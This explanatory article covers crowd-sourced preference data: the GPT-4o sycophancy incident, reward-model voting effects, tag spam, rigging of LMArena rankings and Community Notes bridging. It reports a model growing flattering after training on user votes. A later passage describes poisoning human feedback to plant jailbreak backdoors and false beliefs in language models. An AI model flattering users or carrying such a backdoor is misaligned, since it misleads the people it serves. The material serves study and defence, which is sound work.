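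This was OpenAI's early assessment. The explanation is plausible, especially since Meta's model changed in a similar way, but we don't know how much of the flattery came from the votes. OpenAI thought each of the changes might have contributed, and it did not report how the model behaved with only the thumbs signal removed.

The votes also influenced the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between replies, and how they used ChatGPT. These results and those of its automated tests were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users seemed to like the model.

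Using similar votes for training and testing made the fault hard to see. If people tend to upvote flattery, training on their votes will make a model more flattering, and the same kind of votes will then make it look better. The expert testers could notice the change because they applied a different standard.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the incident, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how somebody feels on reading a reply, but if the reply encourages them to quit a job, its value may not become clear for months. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. Better measures of satisfaction over time would reduce this problem, but OpenAI also conceded that a single default personality could not suit all of its 500 million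 weekly users at the time.

### One score for a divided crowd

Votes can cause problems for a reward model even if every voter is honest and careful. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when people's choices depend on something that the reward model doesn't receive as input. They call this "hidden context", and it can be the voter's identity, the instructions the voter followed, or even the day of the week.

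They proved that the Bradley-Terry model then ranks options by their Borda count. This voting rule gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, summed over all voters. If every pair of options is equally common in the data, ranking options by their average chance of beating a rival gives the same order.

The reason lies in how the scores fit the data. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of people who prefer option *i* to option *j*. The scores fit best when, for every option,

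$$\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The left side sums how often the option actually wins against each rival, and the right side sums how often the model predicts it will win. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the option with the most actual wins must get the highest score.

Suppose a chatbot can give three replies to a question. Reply A is long and thorough, B is brief, and C is B with a mistake added. In a crowd of 100 people, 60 like detail and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40 dislike long replies so much that they rank the three B, C, A. The table shows how many people prefer each reply to each of the others.

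| Reply | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count per voter | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

Suppose 100 people compare replies A, B and C in pairs. A beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, but B gets the highest score because everybody prefers it to C. The fitted formula predicts that about 58 people would choose B over A, although only 40 do. If we remove C and fit the scores again, A's score is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. Adding a reply that nobody considers the best can therefore change which of the other two wins, and anyone who can add replies may be able to exploit this.

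B could be a sensible compromise for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same reply, since nobody ranks B last, whereas 40 people rank A last. The result's dependence on C is harder to defend, because C adds no information about whether people prefer A to B.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model that can give any option any score. Real preference data rarely meet these conditions. For instance, if hardly anyone had compared B with C, A could have come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the links between voting theory and machine learning, relays another objection from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of replies that changes during training. The Borda count is therefore a guide to how reward models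 treat disagreement, but it doesn't describe every model exactly.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it gains users an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but they vote against it four to one, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out.

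Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, because a vote from someone who gains 20 units looks the same as a vote from someone who gains one. They caution that giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. Later work has proposed other ways to count the votes of a divided crowd, but a developer who wants to know how much something matters to people has to ask them more than which reply they prefer.

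Mixing votes on different questions causes a similar problem. In a data set from Anthropic, people chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

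| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people on which reply was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was nearly as accurate on helpfulness as the first one, but it still ranked the harmful reply higher a quarter of the time. Nothing in its input indicated which standard applied to a given pair. Recording which question each vote answered would let developers train two reward models and decide for themselves how to combine them.

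### Weighting votes from different sources

Developers who combine votes from several sources need to decide how much to trust each one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning a weight for every comparison. Several of the researchers work at Arena, which runs LMArena, and their main source was 155,577 votes by LMArena users.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the same reply as the voter in only 68.1% of these comparisons, where coin tosses would agree half the time, which is a sign that such votes are noisy. We would expect about this much agreement if the voter and Gemini each picked the better reply 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. We would also expect it if Gemini were always right and voters were right 68% of the time, or the reverse. Differences in taste could produce the same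 figure without any mistakes, so the agreement rate doesn't show how many of the votes are wrong. Several people's votes on the same pair, as in the Community Alignment data, are more informative.

The weighting method needs a small target set of trusted comparisons, which plays the role of a gold set. Training starts with equal weights. The researchers then calculate how the loss on the target set would change if each training example counted slightly more. In its basic form, the update is

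$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example *i* and *η* sets the size of the step. An example that would raise the target loss loses weight, and one that would lower it gains weight. The researchers repeat this many times. Unlike methods that discard examples with a high loss, this one can keep a surprising vote if it helps on the target set.

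In the most demanding test, Driss and colleagues trained on Arena votes and tested on mathematics, science and coding, using labels from annotators with relevant expertise or from checks of mathematical correctness. Without weights, the loss was 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 from giving each answer a 50% chance. With weights, it fell to 0.557. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 52% and 57% for the preferred answer. Weighting helped, but the result is still modest, although the loss also penalizes overconfidence and so doesn't directly measure how often the model picked the right answer.

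The method also helped with unreliable sources. When the researchers mixed in comparisons from a set of 10,000 that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, weighting restored performance in almost all cases. In another test, they combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 choices by Gemini. This mixture did worse than the human votes alone when the two sources were weighted equally, but better than either source alone when the weights were learned.

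Trusted comparisons could also be used directly as training data, so Driss and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed number of them between setting the weights and training. At every size they tried, using 250 to set the weights and the rest for training gave a lower loss than training on all of them. This is useful for anyone who can collect only a small set of trusted comparisons.

Learning a separate weight for each vote doesn't help with votes that arrive later, so the researchers also trained a simple formula that calculates a weight from the text of the prompt and the two replies. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters improved models of up to 7 billion, and the formula also worked on votes outside its training data.

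All of these models are small by current standards, and the tests measured how well reward models predicted preferences or ranked chatbots, not what happens when a language model trains against the weighted reward. A reward model can have a lower average loss and still greatly overrate a rare phrase, and a search for high scores would then find that phrase. The weights can't be negative, so the method can give a misleading vote zero weight but can't reverse it.

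The choice of target set matters most when people disagree. In the example with three replies, the method would tend to give more weight to votes for thorough answers if the 60 people who like detail had supplied the trusted comparisons, and to votes for brief ones if the other 40 had. The loss on the target set could fall in both cases, because the method treats the preferences of whichever group supplied the comparisons as correct.

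## How can crowd labels be manipulated, and which defences help?

Some people supply false labels for profit. Markines, Cattuto and Menczer (2009), in *Social Spam Detection*, describe how this works on bookmarking sites. A spammer copies or generates text, surrounds it with advertisements, and posts links to it under popular tags. One spammer on Delicious used two identities to tag a Russian pornography site *music*, *news* and *software*. Bookmarking sites suited spammers because posting was easy and anonymous, and because email providers and search engines already had strong defences.

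False tags can also hurt a rival. Koutrika, Effendi and colleagues (2007), in *Combating Spam in Tagging Systems*, imagine a shoe company that tags many pages *buy shoes* but not its competitor's, so shoppers who search for the tag have trouble finding the competitor.

Hashtag hijackers take over a hashtag that already has an audience, often for attention or political effect rather than money. In 2014 the New York police asked people to post photos of themselves with officers under #myNYPD, and many posted pictures of police violence instead. In 2020 fans of Korean pop music flooded #WhiteLivesMatter with music clips to drown out racist posts. The first case would do little harm to a model that recognises police uniforms, since the photos still showed police officers. The second could teach a model to associate a political slogan with pop singers. Mahajan and colleagues found that random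 wrong hashtags did little damage, but hijackers' errors are not random, because they attach the same wrong hashtag to the same kind of picture.

### How much of a folksonomy can be spam?

On BibSonomy, a site for sharing bookmarks and academic references, spammers greatly outnumbered other users. In a public data set from 2008, the site's moderators had classed 25,000 of 27,000 users (93%) as spammers, though a single spam link was enough for them to do so. Kater and Jäschke (2016) report in *You Shall Not Pass* that over ten years the site received more than 150 times as many registrations from spammers as from ordinary users.

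These figures count accounts, not tags, and a small academic site may not resemble Flickr or Instagram. Still, anyone who trained on BibSonomy's raw records would mostly be learning from spammers. Spam also distorts the relations between tags. Markines and colleagues warn that if spammers often put *software* and *sex* on the same links, a program that measures similarity by co-occurrence will rate the two as related.

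Koutrika and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much spam a tagging site can tolerate. In their main set-up, 1,000 imaginary users each added ten tags to a collection of 10,000 documents, and the malicious ones chose wrong tags at random. The researchers then searched for a tag and scored the top ten results by

$$\text{SpamFactor} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{wrong results}} 1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 1/i}$$

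where *i* is a result's position. A wrong result in first place gives a score of 0.34, while wrong results in ninth and tenth place together give 0.07. Koutrika and colleagues considered anything below 0.1 tolerable. Ordinary search methods stayed within that limit when fewer than about 2% of users were malicious, and did badly when more than 12% were. Real spammers don't choose tags at random, so these thresholds are only a rough guide, but BibSonomy was far beyond them.

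### How well does spam detection work?

Krause, Schmitz and colleagues (2008), in *The Anti-social Tagger*, found that spammers could easily manipulate BibSonomy's lists of recent and popular posts. They trained a program to recognise spammers, and Kater and Jäschke give its best result as an AUC of 0.936, which means it ranks a randomly chosen spammer as more likely to be a spammer than a randomly chosen ordinary user 93.6% of the time. Navarro Bullock (2015), in *Privacy aware social information retrieval and spam filtering using folksonomies*, reports that detection worked best when it combined clues from users' profiles, activity, tags and location.

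Markines and colleagues got better results by using six clues to identify spammers. The strongest clue was how often known spammers had used the same tags as the user being checked. Their best program classified 98.4% of users correctly and wrongly flagged about 2% of legitimate users as spammers. However, they tested it on only 431 users, about half of them spammers.

The result looks less impressive on a site where most accounts are spam. The published figures imply that the program missed two of the 203 spammers in the test, or about 1%. If it did equally well on all 27,000 BibSonomy users, it would miss about 250 spammers and keep about 1,960 legitimate users, so 11% of the remaining accounts would be spam. If there were 150 spammers for every legitimate user, that share would be about 60%.

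Kater and Jäschke tried to identify spammers at registration, before they could post. Their first results were almost perfect, but only because they had included the test accounts when calculating some clues, such as the number of known spammers at the same internet address. After they corrected this, their best program had an AUC of 0.912. One version that used all their clues missed only 3% of spammers at its standard setting, but it flagged 2,478 of the 3,614 legitimate users. They note that a working system would need a higher threshold for calling someone a spammer.

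A researcher who only wants training data can tolerate wrongly flagging more honest users than a website can, because discarding their tags doesn't lock them out. But discarding those tags can bias the data. A user's country and whether they had a university email address were among Kater and Jäschke's most informative clues, so a strict filter could remove most honest users from some countries.

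### Trusting agreement, or a moderator

Koutrika and colleagues also tested a method that needs no list of known spammers. It gives more weight to people whose tags often match other people's. When malicious users acted independently, this halved the spam in search results. It was much less effective when they colluded, because their identical false tags counted as agreement and made them look reliable. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness when one annotator copies another.

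In another defence, a moderator checked 5% of the documents and deleted every tag by any user who had tagged one of them wrongly. This cut spam nearly in half in searches that ignored tag counts. A spammer with ten tags on random documents has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being caught, and one with 50 tags has a 92% chance.

The simulation assumed that honest users never make mistakes. If 2% of an honest user's tags are wrong, the chance that any given tag is both wrong and checked is 0.1%, so a user who has added 500 tags has a 39% chance of losing them all. The rule would be hardest on the most active taggers, who supply much of a folksonomy. Deleting only the wrong tags and reviewing the account more closely would be safer, but it takes more of the moderator's time.

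### Moving a model up a leaderboard

A high ranking in a chatbot arena can bring a company users and investment, which gives it a reason to cheat. Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of attack using a public dataset of over 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models.

In strategic voting, people vote for whatever helps a particular model, even if they think the other reply is better. They can help it even in comparisons that don't include it, because its score also depends on how strong its rivals seem. Suppose people compare models A, B and C 100 times per pair. A and B win 50 times each against one another, A beats C 60 times, and B beats C 70 times. With C's Bradley-Terry score set to 0, B leads with 0.69 to A's 0.55. If somebody then adds 30 votes for C over B, the scores become 0.31 for A and 0.22 for B, so A takes the lead without receiving any new votes.

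On the LMArena data, up to 10,000 strategic votes raised one model by 20 places and 23 models by more than 10 places. A simpler voting rule that needs far less computation raised models by up to 15 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

Voters are not supposed to know which models they are comparing, but Fleisig and colleagues could often identify a model from its replies. When one reply in four came from the model they were looking for, they guessed right more than 80% of the time for most open models and 40% to 50% of the time for three of OpenAI's models.

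In strategic prompting, a voter asks the kinds of questions that the favoured model is good at and then honestly votes for the better reply. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when researchers added comparisons in Hungarian. When they sorted prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, a model could gain up to 14 places.

In strategic nomination, a developer helps one model by submitting others that lose to it but beat its rivals. This works for the same reason that adding a worse reply could change the winner in the example with long and brief replies. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model moved one competitor from 19th place to 4th, although most gains were between one and seven places.

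| Attack | Who can do it | Are the votes honest? | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Voters | No | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | Voters | Yes | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Developers | Yes | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Developers and voters | Yes | 45 places |

The gain of 45 places came from nomination and prompting together, without strategic voting. A gain that large was unusual, since only nine models in that test rose by more than ten places.

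A model's rank on a leaderboard can depend on which other models are included, even if nobody cheats. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from the real data, and this moved other models by up to four places. Part of the effect came from having fewer votes, because removing the same number of votes at random also caused some movement.

### How realistic are these attacks?

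Fleisig and colleagues added votes to stored data and did not try to manipulate a live leaderboard. Their largest attacks added about 10% as many votes as the data set already contained. The number of votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so an attack on the same scale would take about 500,000. Its coding and search leaderboards have around 100,000 votes each and are much easier targets.

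Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used a larger set of about 1.7 million votes on 129 models from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena. They first considered an attacker who votes dishonestly only when the favoured model appears. With more than 190 models on the site, that happens in about 1% of comparisons. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), in whose study raising a model by one place this way took over 10,000 comparisons near the bottom of the ranking and over 20,000 near the top. Most of those comparisons did not include the favoured model.

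Attackers who also used the other comparisons raised models by about ten places on average with 20,000 new votes, compared with four for the narrower attack. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced this gain by only about one place. In a more realistic test, where a program had to predict which models had written the replies, the stronger of two strategies produced a gain of about five places on a leaderboard of 25 models. Min and colleagues had warned the site about the problem in September 2024.

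A model is easier to move up a ranking when many others have slightly higher scores. Fleisig and colleagues found that this crowding was the best predictor of how far strategic voting could lift a model. It may help explain why 20,000 votes were enough to gain ten places in Min and colleagues' tests, several of which started with the favoured model in about 92nd place, while Fleisig and colleagues used a much larger share of votes. Because crowding affects the number of places gained, that number is a poor measure of how much better a model appears to be. Somebody choosing between two models should look at the difference in their scores and treat a small one as a tie.

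### The dispute over private testing

Companies may also gain an advantage without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that LMArena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. It identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

When a company picks the highest of many scores, luck has usually inflated that score. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of five points, the highest will be about ten points too high on average. If the versions differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Rescoring the released version with new votes would remove the luck, but the company would still have picked the version that arena voters like best.

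*The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI received 20.4%. A company can use such data to train models that suit the arena's voters. In the paper's experiments, extra arena data improved results by up to 112% in relative terms, which would raise a win rate of 20% to about 42%. These results were on ArenaHard, a separate test designed to resemble the arena, so they don't show how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard.

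LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions, saying that every developer could submit more models for testing, so it was not unfair for one company to test more than another. This is a reasonable defence of the rules on who may take part, but small developers may not be able to afford 27 versions. Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated. Their own attacks would also work on a leaderboard that treated every company equally.

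### From a false ranking to false training data

A false ranking misleads people choosing a model. Researchers can also train reward models on the same votes, as Driss and colleagues did with votes from LMArena. However, an attack that badly distorts a ranking may do little harm to training data.

Strategic prompting and nomination can work even when every vote is an honest choice between two replies. A reward model's training data would contain an unusual number of Hungarian prompts or replies from weak models, but the labels would be right. However, Fleisig and colleagues point out that if a developer reuses the skewed prompts to test new models, the test will favour models similar to the one the attacker promoted.

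If 10,000 strategic votes are added to 100,000 honest ones and all favour the worse reply, about 9% of the labels are wrong. When such errors are spread evenly, they weaken the difference between good and bad replies by about 18% but don't reverse it.

Far fewer votes can do damage if they all concern something rare. Suppose a phrase appears in one of the two replies in 100 out of 100,000 comparisons, and voters are indifferent to it, so the reply containing it wins 50 times. An attacker then adds 300 votes for replies with the phrase, about 0.3% of the data. Those replies have now won 350 times out of 400, odds of seven to one, and the reward model learns to score them about 1.95 points higher (ln 7).

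Experiments confirm that a small share of false labels can affect a model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr simulated annotators who preferred harmful replies whenever a prompt contained a secret word. When they did this in 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful replies to prompts with that word fell from 75% to 44%. The attack carried over reliably to the language model trained with those rewards only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, so that stage of training gave some protection. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues found that adding false preferences equal to 1% to 5% of the original data could make a model mention a chosen person or company favourably or unfavourably.

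Attackers can also use votes on a chatbot's replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, reports that a single user's prompts and votes could plant false information in a model later trained on them, and that the model then repeated it to other people. These were research experiments, and a company that limits each user's influence and combines votes from millions of people would be harder to attack. But a low overall share of bad votes does not show that the data are safe, because an attacker can concentrate on one subject.

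### Verified accounts

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that arenas should require voters to log in and verify their identity. If each account can cast 50 votes a day, an attacker needs 200 accounts to add 10,000 votes in one day. The limit is a serious obstacle only if each account requires a different real person, since a program could otherwise create the accounts. They also recommend that sites stop people from looking at many comparisons without voting, because attackers can use this to wait for the comparisons that matter most to them.

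They did not measure how well either step works. Verification also puts off casual visitors and people who value their privacy, so it may change whose preferences the arena records. Verification does not prevent strategic nomination, and limits on submitting many similar models would be more useful against it.

### Looking for unusual votes

Min and colleagues tested three ways of detecting suspicious votes. The simplest temporarily ignored users who gave the same response many times in a row. Against a crude attack, this removed 80% of the attackers' gain. Another compared each person's votes with those expected from ordinary users. It detected some attacks well, but when attackers mixed in ordinary-looking votes, the detection rate fell to 20% and they lost less than 15% of their gain.

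The third method ignored individual votes that went against a strong favourite. With its strictest version, the strongest attacks shifted a model's rank by six or seven places instead of about ten. The method also discards honest votes. If one model really wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the filter removes the 25% it lost, so the model appears to win every time. Mistakes in the existing ranking also become harder to correct, because the votes that could correct them are the ones the filter treats as unusual.

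Detection can therefore make an attack harder, but Min and colleagues could not stop it completely. A large group whose members each cast a few dishonest votes would be especially hard to find. Bridging, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree, could limit such a group's influence.

### Balancing by prompt type

Fleisig and colleagues propose countering strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Suppose a model wins half of its comparisons in most languages and 80% in Hungarian, which makes up 1% of the votes. Its overall win rate is 50.3%. If an attacker adds 10,000 Hungarian votes to the original 100,000, the overall rate rises to 53%. But if each of 40 languages has equal weight, the extra votes don't change the overall rate.

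The drawback is that small groups are measured imprecisely. With only 20 votes in a language, a win rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, yet that language would count as much as English. An operator could instead fix each language's weight at its usual share of the votes, which would also stop the attack. Both methods require someone to choose the groups, and an attacker can look for a kind of prompt that the groups don't separate. Fleisig and colleagues describe a mathematical version that reduces the effect of many similar comparisons without fixed groups, but they present it only as a theoretical proposal.

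### Harmonic weighting

Fleisig and colleagues did test a defence against strategic nomination. They first rank the models by how many others each one beats head to head, then give wins by the model at rank *r* the weight

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

and fit the Bradley-Terry scores as usual. With *β* at 0, every win counts equally. With *β* at 0.75, wins by the first model have a weight of 1, while wins by the tenth have a weight of about 0.33. An attacker therefore gains less by adding weak models to take wins from a rival.

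The idea comes from real elections. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and studies of its politics found that strategic voting and nomination were effective there. The same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru, which uses a version that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on.

The table shows how far strategic nomination could raise models in the ranking at different values of *β*. The last column measures how closely each ranking matches the ordinary one before any attack, where 1 means identical.

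| *β* | Average largest gain per model | Largest gain for any model | Similarity to the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 places | 14 places | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 2.63 places | 10 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 places | 8 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 places | 12 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues preferred a value of 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average gain. A value of 0.5 looks at least as good, because it reduced both figures and changed the ranking less. With 0.75, about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models swap places even without an attack, and we can't tell from this test whether those changes make the ranking more accurate. The researchers have not yet tested the method against the other attacks.

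Harmonic weighting also leaves the votes themselves unchanged, so it can't protect a reward model trained on them. The weights that Driss and colleagues learned for each comparison are more useful for that purpose. But those weights depend on a small set of trusted comparisons, and if attackers can add to that set, a few hundred false votes could determine which of the other votes count.

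## Can better ways of counting find what different groups agree on?

Weights learned from trusted comparisons favour whichever group supplied those comparisons. Bridging instead favours items rated highly by people who usually disagree with each other. No one has to choose a trusted group, and a large group can't get an item ranked highly with its own votes alone.

The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings pass a bridging test. TikTok, YouTube and Meta have introduced similar systems. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, people who disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful.

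### How the formula separates agreement from numbers

The model comes from *Birdwatch* (2022). A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and the predicted rating of note *n* by rater *u* is

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean, the rater intercept $i_u$ measures how lenient the rater is, and the note intercept $i_n$ measures how helpful the note is. The product of the rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ is large when the note suits the rater's point of view.

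The program adjusts all these numbers together until its predictions come close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. It does this without any information about which camp anyone belongs to, but raters who keep agreeing with each other end up with similar factors. On X, these factors closely follow politics, as Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

X's basic rule is to show a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

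Suppose the mean is 0.5 and there are two camps, with rater factors of 1 and −1. Camp A supplies 80% of the raters, and nobody is unusually lenient or harsh. Everyone in camp A approves of a partisan note and everyone in camp B rejects it, so the intercept and factor must satisfy

$$0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

The solution is an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.5. If 90% of each camp approves of another note, its intercept is 0.4 and its factor is 0.

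| Note | Approval in camp A | Approval in camp B | Average rating | Intercept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared | 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

A majority vote would accept both notes. Bridging rejects the partisan one, no matter how large camp A grows. The shared note is exactly on the threshold, so it would need slightly more than 90% approval to pass.

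The penalty for large values also holds back notes with few ratings. In Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, the estimate of a note's intercept is

$$i_n = \frac{\sum_u d_{un}}{N + \lambda}$$

where *N* is the number of ratings, *λ* is the strength of the penalty, and $d_{un}$ is what remains of a rating after subtracting the mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of the rater's camp. If everyone approves, each remainder is 0.5. With an illustrative *λ* of 2, five unanimous ratings give an intercept of only 0.36, while ten give 0.42.

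### What reaches readers

Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the Community Notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Medical claims often have authoritative sources, so this figure may not hold for political disputes. The same paper cites a finding by Slaughter and colleagues that reposts drop by 46% after X attaches a note.

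Most notes never reach readers, though. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes from January 2021 to January 2025 reached "helpful" status, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, attention to most posts has peaked. They also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it. Meta reports publishing about 6% of its notes.

Notes can lack a verdict because raters disagree or because too few people have rated them. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for "helpful" status. Anyone training a model on these data shouldn't treat "needs more ratings" as "unhelpful", just as they shouldn't treat a missing tag as a "no".

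The strongest objection to bridging is that it can suppress claims that are true but divisive, and even unlimited ratings would not fix this. If 95% of camp A and 40% of camp B approve of an accurate note, its average rating is 0.84 but its intercept is only 0.175, so X would not show it. One defence is that a note camp B distrusts may not persuade camp B, and that the alternative is to give somebody the authority to decide what is true. That is a reasonable argument for using bridging to label political posts in public, but a poor one for using it to train a model to answer factual questions, because the model would learn to avoid facts that one camp dislikes.

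### A small minority can block a note

The threshold is so high that a few hostile raters can keep a note hidden. Suppose 92 of 100 raters, spread evenly across both camps, approve of a note. Without the penalty, its intercept is 0.42. If five more people with factors of 0 rate it "not helpful", the intercept falls to about 0.38 and the note disappears.

New accounts are well suited to this because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps a rater's factor close to zero until the rater has a longer record. The formula therefore treats a new partisan as neutral and can't attribute the hostile rating to the rater's camp.

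Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that had become "helpful" about three hours after its author proposed it. The note lost that status after about 24 hours. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, since later votes from ordinary raters could also have done so. The Tow Center investigated the case and found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

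Truong and colleagues tested the system's limits by running X's published code on simulated ratings. With honest raters, the algorithm missed 1.3% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note. When each rater saw only a small share of the notes, as on X, it consistently missed more than 40%. The researchers then added raters who voted down any note they considered good enough to publish. Once about 12% of raters always did this, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

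X has a filter that removes people whose ratings often conflict with the final verdicts. In a simulation, the filter worked while hostile raters were rare, but once they made up around 12% of raters, they began to change the verdicts, so the filter no longer removed them. The threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions, and we don't know how many real raters behave this way. But the result shows why a filter that relies on consensus can fail suddenly.

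Goyal and colleagues propose giving raters different amounts of influence by replacing the note intercept in the formula with $\rho_u i_n$, where $\rho_u$ measures how strongly a person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after accounting for that person's camp. Someone who always votes for one side gets a low value, even though their ratings are easy to predict. If half of the raters have a value of 1.5 and half 0.5, giving everyone equal influence takes 25% more ratings to reach the same precision.

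On 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to estimate the quality of heavily rated notes equally well. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks. The speed results are promising, but "quality" here still means the estimate from all the ratings, so someone who is right when both camps are wrong would lose influence. An attacker could also gain influence by rating honestly for months and then abuse it. Goyal and colleagues claim protection only against simpler attacks.

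### Notes written by language models

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers' language models propose notes, while people still did all the rating. Li and Bakker built one such system and ran it for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

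Despite these ratings, X showed only 13.1% of the model's notes, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The model had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings instead of 51. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This is good evidence that the late start hurt its notes, although the difference of 0.03 is small and both researchers had a stake in the system.

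By June 2026, a single automated system was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became "helpful", though its notes received only 22% of raters' votes. Miller and colleagues call it the Community Writer. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok language models.

To save volunteers' time, the Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, has Grok models draft notes for them, and rejects weak drafts. It then monitors the ratings and can delete a failing note after as few as three votes. This approach also favours posts on which the camps are likely to agree, so it could produce more successful notes without adding many on divisive subjects. People still covered posts that AI writers missed. On 30% of the posts with a "helpful" note, no AI writer had proposed one.

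Having people help improve the model's drafts has been less successful so far. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which a language model drafts and then revises using raters' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Later versions scored higher on average than first drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

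A shortage of ratings seems to be an important cause. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, and only 41% of those who rated the first version also rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some information from earlier ratings over to each new version. The comparison may also be unfair to collaborative notes, because 76.5% of the posts had no other kind of note and may have been harder to check.

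### Training a model on agreement

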